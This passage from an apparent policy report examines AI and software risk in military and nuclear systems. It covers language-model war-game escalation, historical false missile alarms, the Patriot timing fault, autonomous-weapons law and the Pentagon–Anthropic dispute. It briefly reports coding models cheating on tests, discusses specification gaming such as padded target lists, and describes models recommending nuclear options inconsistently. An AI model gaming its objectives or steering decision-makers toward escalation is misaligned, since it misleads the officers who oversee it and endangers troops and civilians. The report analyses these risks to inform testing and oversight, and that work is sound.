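Five runs of the same model all gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others did not. An aide who asked once would not know that a second attempt might have produced different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

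### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Escalation in these games is not necessarily specification gaming. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated to win was playing the game as designed. It would be specification gaming if the designers had wanted the models to keep the peace but scored them on territory. League and Dawson's third version comes closer to specification gaming, because Red's objective left out the harm of a nuclear war. But the researchers changed the objective to see what would happen, so the result did not defeat their purpose.

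An AI model playing a leader in a simulation also has powers that no deployed AI adviser is known to have. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war.

The more realistic concern is that a model might influence people through its analysis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, but Jensen and colleagues note that language models are entering defence work and could still shape the options leaders see. If a staff officer asked a model for five responses to a crisis and two of them were nuclear threats, the officer might come to see such threats as normal.

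It is unclear whether a human adviser would do better. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and their scenarios have no agreed right answers. They cite an earlier experiment in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, but that game offered no nuclear options.

The games are better evidence of how to test an AI adviser than of how often one would recommend war. Testers should give the adviser the same crisis several times, with and without a deadline, and vary the objective. They should also test the complete system that officers will use, since its instructions and documents could make it behave differently from the model alone.

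### No known case in a fielded system

There is no publicly documented case of specification gaming in a fielded weapon or warning system. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 do not count, because they did not result from an optimiser raising its score.

One likely reason for the lack of cases is that most missile-defence software is still built around fixed rules. Secrecy may be another. A military might also have a case without recognising it, because a gamed score looks like success. If a language model had padded a target list in Iran, the evidence would probably be in classified records of what it recommended, what reviewers approved and what the strikes hit.

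## How software faults could cause unauthorised action, and what catches them

Unlike specification gaming, ordinary faults in fielded weapons and warning systems have a long public record. Some made warning screens show attacks that were not happening. One kept a Patriot battery from firing at a real missile. Weapons have also fired without orders, though the inquiries into two well-known cases blamed a broken part and a breach of procedure, not software.

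A false warning becomes dangerous only when people or machines act on it, so it matters which check stopped each one.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a huge Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the military aide William Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

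NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated missiles had somehow reached the regular display. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion to say, as newspapers did and many accounts still do, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD investigated for four months but could not reproduce the failure. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

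The simulated attack was realistic, so NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false. Officers elsewhere could, because they also received data directly from the sensors. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

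Brown wrote that officers ruled out an attack in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off in response to the alarm, though the president was not aboard.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate $16 million test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

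### A failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began to change some of the zeros to 2s.

Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

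Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarm for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the warnings were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers changed in a way that no real attack would produce. NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

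Engineers quickly added a program to catch a repeat of the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause, and the false messages returned. The new program did not stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In later tests, engineers could not make the suspect chip fail.

GAO blamed both the hardware and the lack of software to check outgoing messages. Chips will sometimes fail, but a program that compared each outgoing message with its source data could have caught the stray 2s. NORAD later added such a program and a display of its outgoing messages.

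One aircraft took off on 3 June because of the checking procedure itself. The Pentagon's duty officer called a senior-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling that conference also set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite alarm that the United States had launched a missile. Four more alarms followed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarms were false.

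The satellite had probably detected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana were in line at that moment. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it resembled the glow of a missile's exhaust. The researchers call this a well-supported guess. RFE/RL reports that a computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections but failed.

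Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also had no confirmation from radar or telescopes (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). But the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence against an attack in the first minutes. Missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive and Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, so the radars would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack.

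Petrov's judgement was probably not the last barrier to a Soviet launch, though popular accounts say that he saved the world. It was useful to the people above him, but Pavel Podvig, one of the researchers who analysed the sunlight, told Korducki that Petrov could neither have ordered a launch nor stopped one. The alert went up the chain automatically, and Soviet leaders would have needed further confirmation, including nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before they fired. In 2000, however, Podvig and his co-authors had written that the launch arrangements in force that night were unclear.

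His reasoning would also have failed in 1979, when the screens showed 2,200 missiles, the kind of massive attack he had learned to expect. Comparing the warning with other sensors, which worked for the Americans, could not have helped him much in the first few minutes. The Soviet Union later seems to have dealt with the cause by assigning another satellite to view the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

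### The Patriot that looked in the wrong place

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was supposed to protect the area, but its computer did not track the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer calculated time.

After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would be a moment later. The radar then processed only what it found in that area, called the range gate.

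The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, in which one tenth has no exact form, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, kept only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, so the converted time lost about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted.

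The battery had been running for about 100 hours when the Scud arrived:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 counts = 3,600,000 counts

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's figures imply that a Scud travels about 2 kilometres per second, so an error of a third of a second moved the range gate by nearly 700 metres.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
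|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate. The radar would look in the wrong place, find nothing and drop the track.

This fault caused inaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that no Patriot fired at the Scud. Requiring human approval before software can fire does not protect against software that fails to warn, and it could not have helped here because the computer never presented the crew with a target to approve.

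People had several chances to prevent the failure. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had not, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Israelis' data showed the Army's Patriot office that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses a Scud at a shift of 50%, which it would reach after 20 hours at that rate. GAO found that the officials did not use the data to work this out.

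They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, about when the Dhahran battery began its long run, they warned Patriot units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack. Until then, the crew could have cleared the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them to.

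The software was also doing a job its designers had not planned for. They had built Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, before an enemy could find it. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast as the aircraft. These changes made the small error, harmless in the original role, fatal.

### Weapons that fired without a valid order

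On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were practising with eight anti-aircraft guns at Lohatlha, an army training centre. One gun stopped working and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left along the line of other guns and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The crew had permission to shoot at targets on the ground in front of them, but nobody had ordered the gun to turn.

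The guns were in manual mode on the day of the accident, according to the defence minister's statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place, while in electric mode a computer keeps the barrel within set limits. Early reports had suggested a software fault. ITWeb reported days after the accident that the military was investigating whether a glitch was responsible, and the accident still appears in discussions of killer robots.

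A board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors then found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The dispute since then has been about negligence. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police ruled out both a software glitch and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed. He said the evidence suggested that the crew's gun lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a safe arc and cut its power if it starts to. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* describes how an opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, later demanded that the government publish the inquiry's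 full report, partly because the gun should also have had other safety pins.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch. In August, the Indian Air Force said instead that a court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed them.

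Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation and rejected India's conclusions as inadequate. One of the dismissed officers challenged his dismissal in an Indian court, arguing that he had been trained for maintenance, not operations. No published finding blames software, but nobody has published the full inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much the launcher's design contributed.

The two accidents are still useful evidence about software, because a software fault would have to get past the same kinds of barrier. In South Africa, the part that should have stopped the gun from moving had worn out unnoticed. In India, if the inquiry was right, people did not follow the procedure that served as the barrier.

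### What stands between a fault and a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the American false alarms never came close to causing the launch of a nuclear weapon, because people had to act at every step. They were right, but people could act well only because other parts of the system gave them time and evidence.

The evidence came from independent warning paths. Satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts as well as to NORAD's computers, so an officer could compare the two versions. Other radars reported only to NORAD, and their data reached everyone else through the computers that had failed. Adding more sensors of that type would have helped less than adding another direct line, because one fault in NORAD's computers could affect the data from all of them. Two sensors should not share software for the same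 reason.

A separate release path means that a warning cannot turn into an order. In 1980, the false messages could make a screen show 200 missiles, but they went to people, and the screen was not connected to a launcher. Hart and Goldwater advised keeping this separation in the organisation too, with one group deciding whether an attack is happening and another managing the response. Officers they consulted agreed, though the senators admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

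Physical interlocks block an action unless some condition holds, whatever the computer commands. For example, if a program wrongly ordered an anti-aircraft gun to turn towards friendly troops, a steel end-stop would prevent it. The stop is valuable because it doesn't share the program's faults, but it can fail too, and more than a fifth of South Africa's guns had sheared pins. Interlocks need as careful inspection as the software they guard against.

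Human authorisation works best when the person has information that the faulty component did not supply. The officers in 1979 and 1980 had such information, but the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 mostly did not. Authorisation also depends on people knowing the procedure and following it, as the Indian inquiry suggests.

Finally, designers can make a system fail into a safe state. A single wrong digit could turn NORAD's old line-check message into an attack warning. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format so that it had no space for a number of missiles. If a faulty chip corrupted the new message, it would become nonsense, and staff would call a technician. This change probably did more to prevent a repeat than extra vigilance could have.

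No failure state is safe in every respect. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed without warning its crew, in a way that could not hurt a friendly aircraft but left the barracks undefended. A timer prompting the crew to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the battery working until the new software arrived.

A false alarm can do harm through the precautions it sets off, even if it never comes close to causing a launch. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines, since bombers need every minute to escape a real attack, but Soviet officers might have noticed the engines starting. When journalists asked whether an American alert could cause a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the 1979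 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials were too reassured by these episodes, because the alarms came at fairly calm moments. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a severe crisis, officers might have gone further than starting engines. Sagan also thinks blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the system allowed such small errors to spread so far.

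Strategic Air Command tightened its alert procedure after June 1980. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, but under the new rule, in most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data. False reports still continued after the repairs, according to GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

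### How much a clean test record proves

Testing should find faults before they reach a crew, but a run of successful tests proves less than people often assume. Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing each time, and each test is independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, set this chance to 5%:

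(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is no higher than 1%.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

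The first two rows require the exact formula because their numbers are small. A program that mislabelled 1% of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as missiles would have made 410 errors. One failure in 300 tests would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring because officers had judged it correctly. Officers also dismissed a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980, the alarms of 3 and 6 June that year, and the Soviet alarm of 1983. If we treat those five as independent tests of human judgement, they are compatible with people misjudging almost half of all such alarms. The true error rate is probably much lower, because duty officers handled thousands of minor alerts in those years without disaster, but the famous cases alone cannot show that it is.

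The rule also assumes that tests resemble real use. A Patriot might have passed 300 eight-hour tests against simulated Scuds, and engineers could then have claimed a failure rate below 1%. Yet the system would have failed every time it ran for 100 hours, and more eight-hour tests would never have revealed the problem. After Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test.

Software changes also weaken the evidence, because tests of an older version reveal little about code that has since been rewritten. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the crisis and war, and modern systems change much more often. The problem is worse for systems that learn, because retraining can change their behaviour in cases that nobody meant to affect.

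GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s, found that the Pentagon had tested some software against inaccurate models and had skipped tests of whole systems working together. Such tests matter for Golden Dome because it is meant to connect many weapons and sensors that already work separately.

The shield's first two large tests took place by August 2026, at least one of them at White Sands in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said the aim was to make them the biggest yet and to put stress on the test sites, according to DefenseScoop. He promised bigger and more complex tests over the next year if Congress provides the money. The Pentagon has not published detailed results, and even two perfect tests would rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence.

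The tests are still worth holding. Gibson said that the programme wants "to learn where failure is", and a test that finds a fault is more informative than one that passes. But two tests cannot justify letting the system fire by itself. To show that its software rarely reports false attacks, engineers would need to run it for long periods of ordinary operation with the weapons disconnected and count how often it would have fired at nothing.

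One fault to look for, given the 1979 alarm, is simulated missiles entering Golden Dome's live data. In 1979, officers noticed the first inconsistencies within a minute but needed nearly six minutes to rule out an attack. An orbital interceptor would have to reach a solid-fuel missile within about three minutes of launch. If the fault occurred while Golden Dome was in a fully automatic setting, the interceptors could be fired before anyone had finished checking.

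### What a mathematical proof can add

In formal verification, engineers write down precisely what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that it does so for every permitted input, including inputs that were never tested. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Such a proof can show, for instance, that no permitted input will make a program crash with a memory error. But the method has long been too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

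AI models that write proofs could make the method much cheaper, so a contractor could afford to prove much more about the parts of military software that suit it. There are many such parts, including programs that pack messages, check codes or convert units.

Trying to prove the software correct could have exposed the Dhahran fault. Suppose the specification had required the range gate to stay within 50 metres of its correct position however long the system ran. Engineers would have been unable to prove this, because the error reaches 55 metres after eight hours, and the failed proof would have led them to the clock. But they would have had to think of including "however long the system ran" in the specification. If they had copied the original assumption that a battery moves every few hours, they could have correctly proved that the software was accurate for the first six hours, but this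 would not have prevented the soldiers' deaths.

A proof that a program conforms to its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. In 2003, a proof that Patriot correctly applied its overly broad definition of a missile would have confirmed only that it would label the descending Tornado as a missile. Similarly, a planning program proven to always find the highest-scoring use of its interceptors would still fire them all at the first wave if the score didn't include the second.

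Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works. In June 1980, a broken chip changed zeros in NORAD's messages, and it would have done so even if the software had been proved correct. Designers therefore need proofs and also checks like the one NORAD adopted afterwards, which compares messages during operation and catches a corrupted number whatever the cause.

Learning systems add a further difficulty because nobody can define "enemy missile" exactly in terms of radar echoes, as a programmer can define a memory error. With such a definition, there would be little need for a learning system. Engineers may still be able to prove limits around the system, for instance that no output from the classifier can release a weapon unless a separate program has received a valid authorisation. For a weapon, this is probably the most useful thing to prove, because it restricts the effects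 of the classifier's mistakes even though it doesn't prevent them.

### Checking software that AI helps to write

New Pentagon software rules that came into force in September 2026 encourage the use of AI to write code but class the result as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers remain responsible for the code, which must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

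The rules also require a record of the models, versions and important datasets that developers used to write or test the software. If investigators traced an accident to one model's tendency to round numbers badly, they should be able to use the record to find every other program that model contributed to.

Human review is the weaker safeguard. A reviewer who reads hundreds of plausible AI-written changes may stop looking for mistakes, as Patriot crews did when supervising a machine that was usually right. The Dhahran error would also have been hard to see by reading the code, since each step looked reasonable and lost less than a ten-millionth of a second. Review would work better if the AI had to supply a proof or a list of its assumptions with the code, and if independent testers used data the model had never seen.

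How closely contractors will follow the rules is uncertain, since Pentagon projects have not always adhered to its guidelines on AI.

Nuclear systems may need a stricter process. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a standard way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Testers would measure how often a model confidently makes false statements when given data like those it will receive in service. They would also examine how readily operators defer to the model, and how well the model and its operators together withstand a simulated attack on the software. Oversight would be stricter where a failure could affect escalation, so an AI model of how warheads age would face fewer requirements than one that interprets warnings.

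It would also give two Pentagon bodies with AI expertise a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, the officials who oversee the arsenal's modernisation. The council currently has no members whose main job is AI. So far this is only a proposal by a fellow in a policy training programme, and it sets no maximum acceptable error rate.

Its most practical recommendation is to test the software with real operators in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that an officer could launch an aircraft by calling a conference to announce that there was no attack. Testers could show a night shift a convincing false attack, with an AI summary that wrongly describes it as real, and measure how long the officers take to find the sensor data that contradicts it. They would have to run the exercise on a separate system,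 which NORAD did not have in 1979.

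## What law and policy reserve for human decision

American policy requires human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, not a law, so the Pentagon can change it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

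### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has chosen.

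*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service on the rule. According to Sayler, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it can then operate without them because the rule does not require manual control.

A ship's captain who writes a doctrine statement for Aegis and switches it on could therefore comply, even if nobody examines the track the computer fires at. The word "appropriate" allows for context, since a captain near a busy airport should probably keep closer control than one in empty ocean. But it also makes a breach hard to prove. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand but sets no minimum time for reviewing a target.

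Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

US defence policy requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the weapon enters service, the head of policy and the vice chairman must approve again, along with the head of acquisition. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

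Congress has used the annual defence bill to make the Pentagon report on how it applies these rules. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Since the fiscal 2026 bill, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, with an unclassified explanation and an expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected, because an open-ended waiver could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

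### The exemption for bases and ships

Many existing missile defences do not need the senior review, though the human-judgement rule still applies to them. The directive exempts weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects, such as missiles, rather than people.

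The exemption appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode or an Aegis ship in Auto-Special, at least when they are defending a base or the ship itself. It makes sense for a gun like the Phalanx, because an attack might kill the crew before they could approve each shot. But the exemption depends on what designers intend the weapon to shoot at, so a defence designed to hit missiles can qualify even if it sometimes mistakes a crewed aircraft for one, as Patriot did in 2003.

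Golden Dome's orbital interceptors seem to fall outside the exemption. They would protect a whole country by striking missiles soon after launch, thousands of kilometres away, which is hard to call local defence of a base. If the Pentagon wants them to fire without a person approving each target, it would apparently need the two reviews or a waiver. The first review should come before formal development, while the design is still fairly easy to change.

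The directive also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon. Maven recommends targets, but people order the strikes, so a commander could rely on it heavily without operating an autonomous weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection because members worried about AI-generated target lists.

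### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and could endanger troops and civilians. But he also said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company should dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

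Missile defence was one of the cases the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about. The Washington Post reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

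The talks failed on 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The phase-out period helps explain why Maven was reportedly still using Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for "all lawful purposes", because voters can remove a government but not a contractor, and an officer should not have to wonder during a battle whether a supplier will object. But the phrase is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the main American restrictions on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

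Coding models cheated in tests even when they understood what their users wanted, which supports Anthropic's argument about reliability. A developer may also know more than its customer about how a model fails. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and the Pentagon can go to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said the agreement barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

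Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate committee's decision to write limits on military AI into the defence bill.

### Trump's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, giving Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring him to review it every year after that. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for changing procurement so that the military could rapidly adopt the most advanced AI models from several vendors. Using several vendors would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms.

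The argument for the order is that AI has changed a lot since January 2023, and an outdated directive could delay useful weapons without making them safer. Trump's text also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

Critics fear that the Pentagon will save time by cutting back the checks. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American and allied troops if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego (2026)). He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego (2026)). That question has some force because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

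The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. Members of the defence committees may find out before the public, because the law entitles them to a briefing on any change.

### The Senate committee's rules

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much more of the policy into law. It approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules, which largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the draft.

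The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while requiring designs that leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also tried to make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
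- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets
- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The record-keeping rule would help investigators detect specification gaming. If software padded a target list to reach the number a commander had asked for, investigators could check the doubtful targets against the evidence for them. Without such records, they might see only that people had approved the list.

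Manual control is a less certain safeguard. It suits a drone that can circle while its operator works out what has gone wrong. But Hawley considered even Patriot's semi-automatic mode too slow for ballistic missiles, so a battery that switched to manual control during an attack might provide no defence. For such a battery, or for an interceptor in orbit, someone must decide in advance whether the system should hold fire or continue when it detects a fault in itself.

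The committee's draft would also create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. The repository could start to show how often crews stop a mistaken shot, a figure missing for both Patriot and Aegis. It would be worse at catching specification gaming, because a gamed score looks like a success and staff report only what they see as failures.

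The committee relied on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for that year proposed a two-thirds cut in funding for this office, which did not oversee Golden Dome's major test in June. Showing that failures are rare takes many tests, so a much smaller office with more systems to examine would probably have to test fewer systems or test each one less.

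The House draft was less strict. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. This would make it clearer who should be held responsible after an accident. A list of sections from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

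### Nuclear launch and nuclear targeting

The Senate committee wrote a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023.

The committee did not ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, the process of choosing what each weapon would hit. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill on 2 June. Planners have used computers for targeting for decades, and a broad ban might stop them from using software that only calculates flight paths or finds errors in a plan.

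But a president chooses from options that planners have prepared, and AI could influence those options long before a crisis. AI software that relied on outdated maps, like those that reportedly did not show the school in Minab, could put the wrong target in a nuclear plan. A president with only minutes to deliberate could not check how each target was chosen.

### What became of the defence bill

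The rules had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on. The House had passed its version on 22 July, but the full Senate had not passed one. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to the legislative record of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The negotiators therefore worked from the Senate committee's draft.

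The committee's announcement did not list the surviving provisions, and it is unconfirmed whether they include the rules on human supervision and the nuclear launch ban. The opening sections of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), cover some related matters, including standards for autonomous weapons against small drones, requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships, and provisions on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports. Both chambers still had to pass the text, and the president had to sign it.

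### A command for autonomous weapons

While Congress was negotiating, the Pentagon began building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating in an initial form by 1 October 2027.

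Hegseth argues that large numbers of cheap drones can defeat expensive older weapons and that the military has adopted drones too slowly. The Senate Armed Services Committee supported a similar idea in June, when its draft permitted a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

An organisation created to field weapons quickly may treat review as an obstacle. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and does not mention human judgement. However, a single headquarters could also make oversight easier. The Army and Navy taught their crews very different attitudes to automation, and one command could set a common training standard and collect reports of near misses.

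Congress must authorise any new combatant command. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress did not legislate, the defence secretary could delegate authorities he already had. Congress might then have less influence over the command's rules than if it wrote them into the law creating the command. The command's mission concerns uncrewed weapons in general, with no mention of missile defence or nuclear forces.

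### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

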